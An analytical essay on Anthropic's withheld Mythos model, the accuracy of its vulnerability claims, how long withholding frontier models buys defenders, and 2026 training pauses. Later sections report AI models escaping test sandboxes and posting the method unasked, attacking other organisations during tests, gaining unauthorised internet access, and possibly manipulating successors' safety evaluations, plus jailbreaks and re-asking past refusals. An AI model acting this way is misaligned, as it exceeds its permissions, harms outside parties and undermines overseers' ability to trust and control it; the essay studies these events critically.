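Soon after the announcement, Stanislav Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* reported that small, cheap models, most of them open-weight, could find some of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Fort is the chief scientist of AISLE, a company whose system for finding and repairing flaws can use models from any developer. He argues that the system around a model matters more than the model, and AISLE would benefit if customers believed this.

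One of Anthropic's main examples was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. Fort gave eight models the function that contained the flaw and some explanation of what the function did, and all eight found the problem. The cheapest model cost $0.11 per million tokens. The 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD was harder to find. One model identified the whole problem, another identified part of it, and one classified the code as sound.

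Readers shared these results widely, often without mentioning how much help the models had. Fort had already found the relevant code, and he sometimes hinted at what kind of mistake to look for. Anthropic had started Mythos on whole programs, where nearly all the code is irrelevant. Fort says his results are an upper limit on what the small models could find without help. He argues that a well-designed system would narrow the search for them, but he didn't test that here.

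When someone gave one of the small models the repaired FreeBSD function, it still reported a flaw. Fort then ran six models three times each on both the original and repaired versions of the code.

| Model | Flawed code: correct answers out of 3 | Repaired code: correct answers out of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 | 2 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 | 0 |
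| Kimi K2 | 3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 | 0 |

A model that reports a flaw in both versions every time hasn't shown that it can tell flawed code from sound code. Half the models in the table did this, so their results don't support Fort's argument. GPT-OSS-120b's result does, because it is a small open-weight model and got every answer right. It was also the model that solved the OpenBSD problem.

AISLE's own record supports him better. He reports that since mid-2025 its system has found more than 180 flaws that outsiders have confirmed, including 15 in OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic. AISLE used a range of models and did not depend on Mythos. Defenders therefore already had useful tools, and the claim that only a secret model could do this work was too strong.

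Fort's tests are much less relevant to Anthropic's main worry, Mythos's ability to turn flaws into working attacks. None of the small models came up with the method Mythos had used against FreeBSD. Several suggested other approaches, but Fort didn't try them. He accepts that Mythos stands out at building attacks and says it is almost certainly an outstanding model.

### How often Mythos was wrong

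Six weeks after the announcement, Anthropic published the kind of figure Khlaaf had asked for. By then, Mythos had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects and rated 6,202 of these flaws as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They judged 90.6% to be real flaws and confirmed 62.4% as high or critical, so more than a third were either false alarms or less serious than Mythos had rated them.

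That record is much better than the false alarms on repaired code would suggest. But Anthropic did not explain how it chose the 1,752 for checking, so they may not be typical of the rest.

In September, Patrick Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) compared Anthropic's claims with its public record of reported flaws. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. He found 202 fixed entries and 245 that Anthropic had withdrawn, which made him doubt Anthropic's latest claim that 91.4% of findings were real.

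The comparison is less damaging than it looks. Anthropic had withdrawn about 9% of the record's 2,736 entries, which is close to the error rate it claimed. More than 2,000 others had gone to the software's maintainers but had no confirmed fix, and the final error rate could be much higher if many of those are also mistakes.

Garrity's evidence on severity is stronger. Among flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude called 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers called only 51.3% that. He also cites Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, a widely used tool for transferring data. Of Mythos's five findings in curl, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability. Five is too few to generalise from, but Anthropic's numbers have looked less impressive as more outsiders have checked them. In April it had reported that its contractors agreed with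 Mythos's severity ratings 89% of the time.

Some of Anthropic's figures conflict. Its dashboard showed 421 fixed flaws when its main record showed 202. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier had already complained of "something fishy about the data" and said the company was asking people to trust it. He also called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos found flaws better than other models.

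Anthropic has a good reason to keep the details of unfixed flaws secret, since publishing them would help attackers. But that reason doesn't apply to totals and error rates, which give an attacker nothing to use. Anthropic could have published at least a rough false-positive rate in April.

### Whether Mythos was a leap

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, felt that "we were played". Marcus, in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, argues that:

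1. Anthropic tested Mythos on an easier task than a real attacker would face, with Firefox's sandbox, one of its main protections, turned off.
2. Open-weight models can already do a fair amount of what Mythos can, at least in a simplified version of the task.
3. Mythos is only incrementally better than other recent models.

His point about the sandbox is correct for the 181 Firefox exploits, but it doesn't apply to the bugs that Mozilla fixed, some of which allowed an escape from the sandbox. The point about open-weight models relies on tests like Fort's and has the same limits.

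The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, makes the fullest case that the improvement was incremental. Researchers had been worrying about this use of language models for years. In 2024 GPT-4 exploited 87% of the known flaws in one set of tests, and Anthropic had already said that Opus 4.6 found more than 500 zero-days. On a well-known cybersecurity benchmark Mythos scored 83.1%, against 66.6% for Opus 4.6, which Newport considers solid progress but no "nightmarish leap". (He also cites the head of Hugging Face and Fort as two separate sources on small models. A reader pointed out that both were describing Fort's experiment.)

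Newport was partly answering the columnist Thomas Friedman, who had written in *The New York Times* that if Mythos became widely available, every criminal and terrorist could hack any major infrastructure. Nothing in the British evaluation supports that claim, and Newport is right to reject it.

But steady improvement can have sudden effects. On Newport's benchmark, a rise from 66.6% to 83.1% cuts failures by about half. The effect can be larger in a long attack, because one failure may end it. If a model has a 90% chance of completing each step of a 32-step attack, it will complete the whole attack about 3% of the time. If its chance on each step rises to 96%, it will succeed about 27% of the time. Real steps vary in difficulty, and a model can often retry one, but the example shows how gradual progress on single skills can look like a new danger to someone who counts completed attacks.

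The British results fit this pattern. Mythos got six steps further than Opus 4.6 on average, a moderate improvement, and was the first model to finish. So Mythos was a real advance in carrying out attacks, but a smaller advance in finding flaws than the headlines suggested. Nobody outside Anthropic had shown that it could beat a well-defended target.

### How a warning can be true and profitable

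A company that sells burglar alarms profits from warning people about burglars, and some of those people do get burgled. The profit is a reason to check the warning, but it doesn't change the risk of burglary.

Suppose you think a new model is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless. Its developer would issue a warning 90% of the time if the model was dangerous but, because it likes publicity, also 60% of the time if the model was harmless. A warning should then raise your estimate of danger only from 50% to 60%. If the developer would warn about a harmless model just 10% of the time, a warning should raise your estimate to 90%. Critics who point to Anthropic's commercial motives give a reason to learn less from its warnings, but not a reason to think the model is safe.

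People can learn more from steps that would be hard for a company to take if its warning were false, such as giving outsiders access to the model. Anthropic let the British institute test Mythos, which would have been risky if Anthropic knew the model was ordinary. The access it gave companies is weaker evidence, because Anthropic chose them and many had business ties with it. Schneier and Lie want independent auditing and funded access for academic researchers, who could also examine the medical devices and industrial systems that large software companies know less about.

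Published error rates are also useful because outsiders can compare them with what maintainers report, as Garrity did. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing a record that made his criticisms possible.

Schneier and Lie also treat the decision to hold Mythos back as "evidence of seriousness", because companies don't usually turn down sales. The strength of that evidence depends on what the sales would have been worth. If Anthropic had too few computers to serve everyone, it gave up less by waiting, and its restraint is weaker evidence of sincerity.

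Readers can also check whether a company's claims are consistent. In June, after the White House restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of a jailbreak, Anthropic examined a demonstration and said it exposed only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Critics had said much the same about Mythos in April. The flaws were different, so Anthropic may have been right both times, but it stressed how unusual its models were when announcing them and how ordinary they were when defending its right to sell them.

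Anthropic could also have avoided some of the suspicion by letting the British institute announce the results and by recruiting its partners quietly. But other software companies would then have had less warning that they needed to prepare. A successful warning also removes some of the evidence that it was needed, because if defenders fix the flaws in time and no great attack follows, sceptics can say there was never much to fear.

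Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, credits Anthropic with "admirable restraint" even though he suspects that the danger was less than it claimed. His main conclusion is that governments need to oversee AI because nobody can separate real concern from fear used as marketing, as a friend who read his draft told him. Without such oversight, he writes, the public is at the mercy of individual chief executives, and some of Anthropic's competitors might well have released a model like Mythos.

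The British evaluation supports him, since it did more to settle what Mythos could do than any argument about Anthropic's character. But the institute could test the model before release only because Anthropic gave it access. The public would most need a government test of a model whose developer had something to hide, but that developer would be the least likely to allow one.

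## How much time holding a model back buys

Building a dangerous model first helps defenders only if they can use it for a while before attackers have something as good. That head start ends when the developer releases the model or when somebody else offers a similar one, whichever happens sooner. If Anthropic withheld Mythos for a year and a competitor released an equally capable model after five months, defenders would get a five-month head start. A developer can choose to withhold its model for longer, but that doesn't extend its lead over competitors.

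How much a head start helps also depends on what defenders do with it. Someone has to find a flaw, check that it's real, tell the software's maintainer, write a fix and get the fix onto people's computers. Until the fix is installed, attackers can still exploit the flaw.

Attackers were already using AI without access to Mythos. Understanding AI recounts that in February 2026, Bloomberg reported that a hacker had used Claude to steal millions of taxpayer and voter records from the Mexican government, and Amazon said Russian hackers had used AI tools to get through more than 600 firewalls. Withholding Mythos denied such attackers only the capabilities it would have added to the tools they already had.

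### From Mythos to Fable 5

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April, sixteen days later. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested both models on the same simulated company network. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May, GPT-5.5 took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, as often as the first version of Mythos had in April. A newer version of Mythos succeeded in 6 of 10, but with so few attempts, chance could easily account for the difference.

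OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) gives a lower figure, 1 success in 10, from AISI's pre-release tests, and AISI's May report doesn't explain the increase. According to the system card, AISI also judged GPT-5.5 the strongest model so far on its shorter exercises, though its lead was within the margin of error.

GPT-5.5 seems to have been weaker than Mythos Preview at writing exploits, the skill that worried Anthropic most. When OpenAI had GPT-5.5 search well-defended software, including browsers, for days at a time, it found credible flaws but never turned them into a complete working attack. Mythos Preview came first in two new academic tests of exploit writing, according to Anthropic, which supported the development of both tests.

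OpenAI collected feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners before releasing GPT-5.5, so it had almost certainly trained the model before Anthropic announced Mythos. That supports the first premise of the build-first argument, that the capability was coming no matter who built it. But it weakens the second premise, because Anthropic's lead in models that can attack weakly defended networks was only about two weeks.

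However, AISI was measuring what GPT-5.5 could do, and the public got a more restricted version. OpenAI gave the institute one version like the public model and another that refused fewer requests. It added safeguards against malicious hacking to the public version and let security professionals apply for versions with fewer restrictions. A week after the release, Sam Altman announced GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered only to defenders of critical infrastructure (Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense* (2026)). So OpenAI was also using gated access, although it had put the underlying model on general sale.

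Anthropic did much the same on 9 June, nine weeks after its announcement. A weaker model, Opus 4.8, answered Fable 5's cybersecurity requests, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Anthropic set the safeguards cautiously, so they sometimes blocked harmless requests, but it said they were triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Dianne Na Penn, who leads product management for Anthropic's research, told Fortune that the company was releasing Fable 5 then because it felt more confident in its safeguards (*Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public*, 2026).

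If those safeguards worked, attackers did not get Mythos's hacking skill on 9 June. Amazon reported its jailbreak three days later, though Anthropic considered the flaws it exposed minor. The head start lasted sixteen days if attackers could easily get round GPT-5.5's safeguards, nine weeks if they could get round only Fable 5's, and longer if both held. Maintainers who heard from Anthropic's staff before the announcement gained up to six more weeks, because the staff began using an early version of Mythos on 24 February.

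### When anyone can download an equivalent

An open-weight model as capable as Mythos would permanently end the head start, because its developer could not recall it or stop users from removing its safeguards.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gave the British institute's first estimate of how far open-weight models trail the frontier at hacking. The best open-weight model AISI tested was GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June. On short exercises, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the simulated company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI concluded that open-weight models were four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

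Safeguards hardly slowed the testers. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but they got past this by asking again. Open-weight models were also cheaper to run. A full attempt at the network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far.

Other estimates are similar. In May 2026, the research group Epoch AI put the lag at about four months. AISI's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* cites outside data showing a gap of four to eight months in general ability. Nathan Lambert's estimate, which the Stimson Center uses, is six to nine months.

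AISI warns against applying the July figure to Mythos. It says its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made, and doesn't support conclusions about abilities other than hacking. If the figure did apply, anyone could have downloaded a model equal to Mythos at some point between August and November 2026.

This warning matters because of how AISI measures the lag. AISI takes an open-weight model that exists today and finds the older closed model it matches. This shows how long developers took to match Opus 4.6, but nobody can know how long they will take to match Mythos until one of them does. If Mythos was an unusually large step, they might need longer than usual.

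A later test suggests that they did need more time. The British institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, K3 beat GLM-5.2 to become the best open-weight model at hacking, but was far behind the leading American models and failed at the hardest levels of exploit writing. It did not refuse requests to help with attacks.

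Defenders may keep some advantage even after a model as capable as Mythos is free to download, because by then they could be using something better. In February, AISI estimated that the length of hacking task a model could reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, by the time open-weight models caught up with today's best closed models, the best closed models would handle tasks roughly two to three times as long. This strengthens the case for building first if defenders get each new model before attackers do. But each new model may find flaws that the last one missed, and maintainers were already struggling to keep up.

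### What defenders repaired

In the first month of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Anthropic did not say how many of the 10,000 flaws the partners had fixed, though there were signs of progress besides the Firefox fixes. Palo Alto Networks put over five times as many patches as usual into one release, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

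Better figures are available for open-source software, because Anthropic publishes a running count that covers flaws of every severity found by Mythos and other Claude models. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a security mailing list, relays the count for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the count for 2 November.

| | 22 May | 2 November |
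|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Maintainers worked much faster, but the backlog still tripled. The true backlog is probably smaller than it looks, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. Also, 3,225 of the November reports had gone to them without an independent check, so some are likely to be mistakes. Even so, almost seven months after the announcement, maintainers had patched only about one in eight of the reported flaws. More than 80% of the patches came after 22 May, when GPT-5.5 had been on sale for a month.

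Anthropic blames a shortage of people. By November, its models had flagged nearly 38,000 possible flaws. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009, but Anthropic had passed only 1,862 of these on to maintainers. Many maintainers are volunteers who already receive many worthless AI-written reports, and some asked Anthropic in May to send its findings more slowly.

Somebody else can find a flaw before Anthropic reports it. Garrity counted 18 cases in which the maintainer had already patched the flaw by the time Anthropic reported it. In an earlier post, VulnCheck described a flaw in OpenSSL that AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic's report. An attacker could have found these flaws instead, but the cases also show that defenders could find and fix some of them without Mythos.

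Companies that repair their own code can move much faster. In May Anthropic reported that business customers had used Opus 4.7, a model already on sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. It didn't say how serious these flaws were, so they may have been easier to fix than the ones Mythos found. But the comparison suggests that engineers who can change the code may matter more than a secret model.

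Mythos found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library in billions of devices, that would have let an attacker set up a convincing copy of a bank's website. The maintainers fixed the flaw, but the fix protects a device only once somebody updates it. Anthropic counts patches and says they may not be widely installed, but it gives no installation figures, which would best show how many people the head start protected.

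The software industry's usual timetable gives a rough idea of how much time defenders need. Researchers publish a flaw 90 days after finding it or, if a patch comes sooner, about 45 days after the patch, so that users have time to update. In May Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. So if Anthropic reported a flaw on 7 April, the maintainer might have patched it by 21 April, and users would have had until 5 June to install the patch. Fable 5 came out four days later. If the maintainer had needed one more week, users would still have been updating when Fable 5 came out. The two-week average is probably too optimistic, since maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported, and nobody knew how long the others would take.

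A patch can help attackers for a while, because they can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Anthropic found that Mythos could turn known but not yet widely patched flaws into working exploits. If attackers had a similar model, users who are slow to update would therefore be in more danger after a patch is released than before.

### When a longer head start helps

Suppose Mythos could find 1,000 serious flaws in the world's software, and defenders find all of them on the first day. Maintainers then fix 100 flaws a month, and each fix takes a month to reach users. If the head start lasts six months, only the fixes made in the first five months reach users before it ends, so 100 × (6 − 1), or 500, of the flaws no longer threaten anyone by then.

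| Head start | 100 fixes a month, 1 month to install | 20 fixes a month, 1 month to install | 100 fixes a month, 6 months to install |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 100 | 20 | 0 |
| 6 months | 500 | 100 | 0 |
| 12 months | 1,000 | 220 | 600 |

When repair is quick, extending the head start by four months protects people from another 400 flaws. When users take six months to install a fix, the same extension achieves nothing, because the head start ends just as the first fixes reach users. In that case, it would be far better to cut installation time from six months to one, which would deal with 500 flaws without a longer head start.

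The open-source figures look most like the middle column. Maintainers were fixing many flaws by their past standards, but very few compared with the number waiting to be fixed. Firefox is closer to the first column because Mozilla has paid engineers and browsers usually update automatically.

Counting flaws can mislead, because an attacker needs only one way in. If defenders deal with 900 of the 1,000, a company whose software contains one of the other 100 may be no safer. But some attacks, including most of those on browsers, need several flaws together, and fixing any one of those flaws can stop the attack.

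Withholding a model has some value even when defenders are very slow to make repairs. Keeping a model like Mythos from criminals for six months prevents the attacks they would have made with it in that time. But if defenders fix nothing during those months, the same attacks can follow later.

### Those without access

Mythos Preview went to about 50 organisations at first. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* says that "millions of organizations" should copy what they did. Most organisations without access benefited indirectly, if at all. For example, a hospital that runs Windows is safer when Microsoft fixes Windows, even if the hospital doesn't use Mythos.

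But Microsoft can't fix the hospital's own mistakes. According to OpenAI's system card, AISI builds its simulated networks around common weaknesses such as unpatched software, badly configured systems and reused passwords. So the strongest independent evidence of what Mythos and GPT-5.5 could do to a company comes from tests full of problems that Glasswing mostly leaves to the company that owns the network.

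A small hospital doesn't need Mythos to improve its defences. Anthropic advises organisations to install patches sooner, require a second proof of identity at login, and keep detailed logs, and it admits that none of this advice is new. The public warning in April may have been more useful to such a hospital than access to the model, if somebody there had the time and money to act on it.

Gated access also depends on keeping everyone else out, and there were reports of unauthorised access to Mythos. How much an intrusion shortens the head start depends on what the intruder gets. A developer can cut off someone using another person's login, but the intruder keeps any exploits they have already written. If a thief copies the weights, the developer can't get them back, and the head start against that thief is over. Each partner a developer adds can repair more software, but also gives intruders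 another way to reach the model.

### Where there is nothing to patch

A head start makes most sense for software because people can repair software in days and copy the repair everywhere, which they can't do for the human body. If a model helped someone design a dangerous virus, defenders would need ways to detect it, treatments and perhaps a vaccine. Even the first Covid-19 vaccines, which were developed extraordinarily fast, took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to approval. That is longer than most estimates of how long open-weight models take to catch up. Those scientists also knew which virus they were fighting, whereas defenders with a few months' access to a withheld model would have to guess.

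Some evidence supports this concern. In its trends report, AISI says that models now outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions in biology and chemistry and at solving problems in laboratory experiments. CAISI found no broad increase in GPT-5.5's biological abilities relevant to national security, compared with a version of GPT-5 that didn't refuse requests. But SecureBio, which tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI, still thought it could help experts with sophisticated planning, and was unsure whether its safeguards would stop a determined user.

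Withholding a model that could help make biological weapons is useful mainly if the developer withholds it indefinitely. Anthropic could reasonably plan to release Mythos's hacking skills more widely once defenders had caught up, but there may be no similar date for a model that can help design a virus. Withholding such a model for nine weeks would only postpone the danger by nine weeks. Being first would give governments useful time if they used it to prepare measures that work against many diseases, such as stocks of protective equipment, or to make companies that sell synthetic DNA check their orders. Both would take much longer than patching a browser, and governments could start on them before anyone builds the model.

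Loss of control is a different risk because the model itself is the attacker and its developer is exposed first. Anthropic asked an early version of Mythos to try to break out of its test environment and email Sam Bowman, and it did. It also posted details of its method on public websites, which nobody had asked for. As with the attack on Hugging Face, keeping the model from the public didn't prevent this.

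Better computer security would still help, since a model that tries to escape or to attack other companies has to exploit the same flaws as a human hacker. Otherwise, a developer with a lead can only use the time to research how to control such systems, and it can't know in advance how much time it needs. Even if the research succeeds, the result spreads less easily than a patch. Mozilla's fix for a flaw in Firefox protects every user who updates, no matter who built the attacking model, but a method Anthropic finds for making Claude safer protects people from another company's model only if that company uses it too.

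## Whether developers hold back when it costs them

A lead gives a careful developer time, but the build-first argument also requires the developer to use that time for caution, even when that means giving up a lot. Four questions help to judge each case from 2026: what did the company give up by holding back, how long did it hold back, who decided, and did it keep training models and using them itself? The company's leaders nearly always made the decision. The cases differ much more in what the company gave up and how much work stopped.

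### A promise to pause that depends on the lead

Anthropic used to promise more than it does now. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the company repeated a commitment from 2023 not to train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptably low. The commitment applied whatever other companies did. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced it. (Its staff began using an early version of Mythos on the same day, which may be a coincidence.)

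Anthropic promises in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) to delay its work in two situations. Both involve "highly capable" models, which in February meant models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

1. Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one. It will then delay development and release until it can argue strongly that it has contained the catastrophic risks, or until it no longer believes it has a "significant lead".
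2. Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Neither of Anthropic's promises covers a careless competitor that is close behind, so the company has not committed to any delay in the situation that supporters of building first worry about most. The first promise also ends when Anthropic loses its lead, so it applies when the company has the least to lose from a delay.

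Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the responsible developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The reasoning is sound if competitors would continue either way, but every developer can reason like this about the others, and then nobody pauses. Anthropic also wrote in February that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it gave up the old commitment before keeping it had done the company much harm.

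People disagree about how firm that commitment ever was. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone at Anthropic who had pushed for the revision pointed out that the company had always been able to change the policy, and had warned that it might if other developers made no similar commitments. They accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving the impression of "binding ourselves to the mast". A reader replied on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy did bind them. They had said this when he asked whether Anthropic had broken an earlier promise not to push AI capabilities forward. The employees denied making a clear promise of that kind and told him to hold the company to its policy instead.

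Anthropic has since softened the revision a little. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances, and said this had already been the case. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* adds that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its promises don't cover. This gives outsiders some information about its intentions, but they can't tell whether it has actually considered pausing.

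The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy propose such changes, and the board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the board's members. No outsider can veto them. In exchange for the looser commitment, Anthropic agreed to publish safety goals and to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside reviewers in some cases. The reports make it easier to see how much risk Anthropic is taking, but they don't oblige it to stop. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call the revision the most significant the policy has had.

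### What the companies stopped in 2026

A company with a weaker promise may still hold back. Anthropic and OpenAI both did so several times during the year:

| Start | Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic | General sale of Mythos | Nine weeks |
| Summer | Anthropic | Some hacking tests and riskier training of unreleased models | Several weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Part of the training for models due for release | Two weeks |
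| September | OpenAI | Public access to GPT-6 Astra's advanced hacking abilities | Open-ended |
| September | OpenAI | Training, testing and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Open-ended |
| November | Anthropic | The first stage of training its next model | At least six weeks |

Withholding Mythos Preview cost Anthropic nine weeks of general sales, or less if the company lacked the computing capacity to serve everyone. Selected customers still paid for the model, Anthropic's staff used it throughout, and by June the company had a newer model to sell.

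The timing of that sale looks bad for Anthropic. According to a timeline by The Next Web, it filed confidentially for a share listing on 1 June, at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. On 5 June it called for the leading AI companies to slow down together, but did not offer to slow down alone. Four days later it released Fable 5, which topped every major benchmark and briefly made Anthropic the clear leader among publicly available models.

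Still, by blocking hacking requests in Fable 5, Anthropic could make most of the money while holding back the hacking ability it feared. But three days after the release, the US government forced it to suspend the model.

OpenAI made a similar division with GPT-6 Astra. On 1 September it classed Astra as its first model to reach "Critical", the highest level of hacking ability in its own safety framework, and two days later it began the release. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, and OpenAI reserved the full abilities for a small group of testers. The company loses some customers who work in security, but nearly everyone else can buy what they want. OpenAI, which controls the timing, also said at the launch that it planned to widen access and loosen the restrictions.

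Restrictions like these might last, partly because they cost developers little money. A company that can profit from a model without selling its most dangerous ability has little reason to drop them. But they are weak evidence of what the company would do if it could not sell the model without that ability.

OpenAI faced that problem with GPT-6.1 Astra, because a filter on hacking requests can't stop a model from exceeding what its users have authorised. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised the concerns. OpenAI shelved the model after paying to train it, which was more expensive than restricting one feature.

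However, shelving a release need not waste the most expensive part of the work. Developers usually start with pretraining, which produces a base model. They then shape how the model behaves with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. If the later stages caused GPT-6.1 Astra's fault, OpenAI could repeat them from the same base model, losing time and some computing but not the pretraining. It could also use the base model in research, whether or not it ever sold anything built on it.

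### Pauses in training

Pausing training is a more serious step than delaying a release, because it can hold up the next model as well as the current one. Both companies paused training in the summer, after their models had attacked other organisations during tests.

Anthropic stopped outside tests of its unreleased models' hacking abilities and briefly stopped its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). For several weeks it also stopped training those models in the riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings where a model practises tasks. Most of the training had resumed by the time Anthropic told the public. OpenAI had already announced a two-week pause, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, described Anthropic as the second of the leading companies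 to reveal one.

OpenAI's September pause went furthest. After a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and stopped its staff from using them. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on 1 October, once the company had barred internet access during training of its most advanced models. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* says that during the pause OpenAI set teams of AI agents to look for ways out of its research systems. They found previously unknown flaws, which the company repaired before restarting.

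So OpenAI used the 11 days for the purpose it had given. It is less clear whether 11 days was enough. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, and nobody outside the company decided when it was safe to resume training.

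The summer pauses and the September one each followed an incident. A company whose software has just broken into someone else's computers has self-interested reasons to stop, including lawsuits, angry customers and the chance that it will soon happen again. Restraint before anything has gone wrong is better evidence for the build-first argument.

Anthropic claims to have held back: on November 30, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and said it would wait longer if it was not satisfied by January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident, or credible fear of one, prompted the delay.

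Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff from building models to working on safety and security, and more than 100 others were following, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. They included some senior technical leaders. The company had set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Moving staff suggests that Anthropic wanted more than good publicity, since it could have announced a delay without reassigning its best engineers.

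Amodei called a six-week delay substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On his figures, the delay would use up about a ninth to a quarter of the lead over China if China didn't slow down too. That is a real sacrifice for Anthropic, because it thinks the lead matters a great deal.

The delay is a smaller sacrifice given how fast Anthropic now works. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, says that METR had studied the company's internal data and interviewed its staff a few weeks earlier. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before, largely because AI was helping with the work. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks of a year, Anthropic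 would achieve in the other 46 weeks what would have taken it 92 weeks at the old speed. Progress didn't stop, because the delay applies to only one stage of training for one model.

Reports of the announcement differ on how much else Anthropic paused. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, a CNN report, says the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models, and that Amodei described the launch delays as costly. It also says Anthropic had kept releasing models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable. Those updates make it hard to tell how much income the paused releases would have brought in.

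### Why keeping a model inside may not make it safer

A developer can use a model it withholds to build the next one faster. Suppose a company needs six months to develop each new model, and its latest makes research 50% faster. If it keeps that model private but gives it to its researchers, the next one will take four months instead of six.

Using a model in this way also gives it influence over its successor. Anthropic warns in its February policy that models used throughout an AI company could manipulate both how later models learn and the evidence people use to judge whether those models are safe. A model with a hidden fault might help write the training code for the next model, then help run the tests that should have caught the fault. Staff would then decide whether to release the new model based partly on results the old one had influenced. Ordinary errors could spread in the same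 way, even if the model were not malicious.

Unreleased models can also do harm during tests, as in the July attack on Hugging Face. KTVU also lists attacks that models from Anthropic, Google and Meta made on other organisations during tests. Google disclosed its case in September, about four months after it happened and only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

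Outsiders also learn less about a model that its developer hasn't released. Anthropic's risk reports cover every model it has released, but they cover an internal model only when the company judges that it could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. This rule is sensible, though it relies on Anthropic's own judgment, and at a minimum it covers any model the company uses for large-scale research without human direction.

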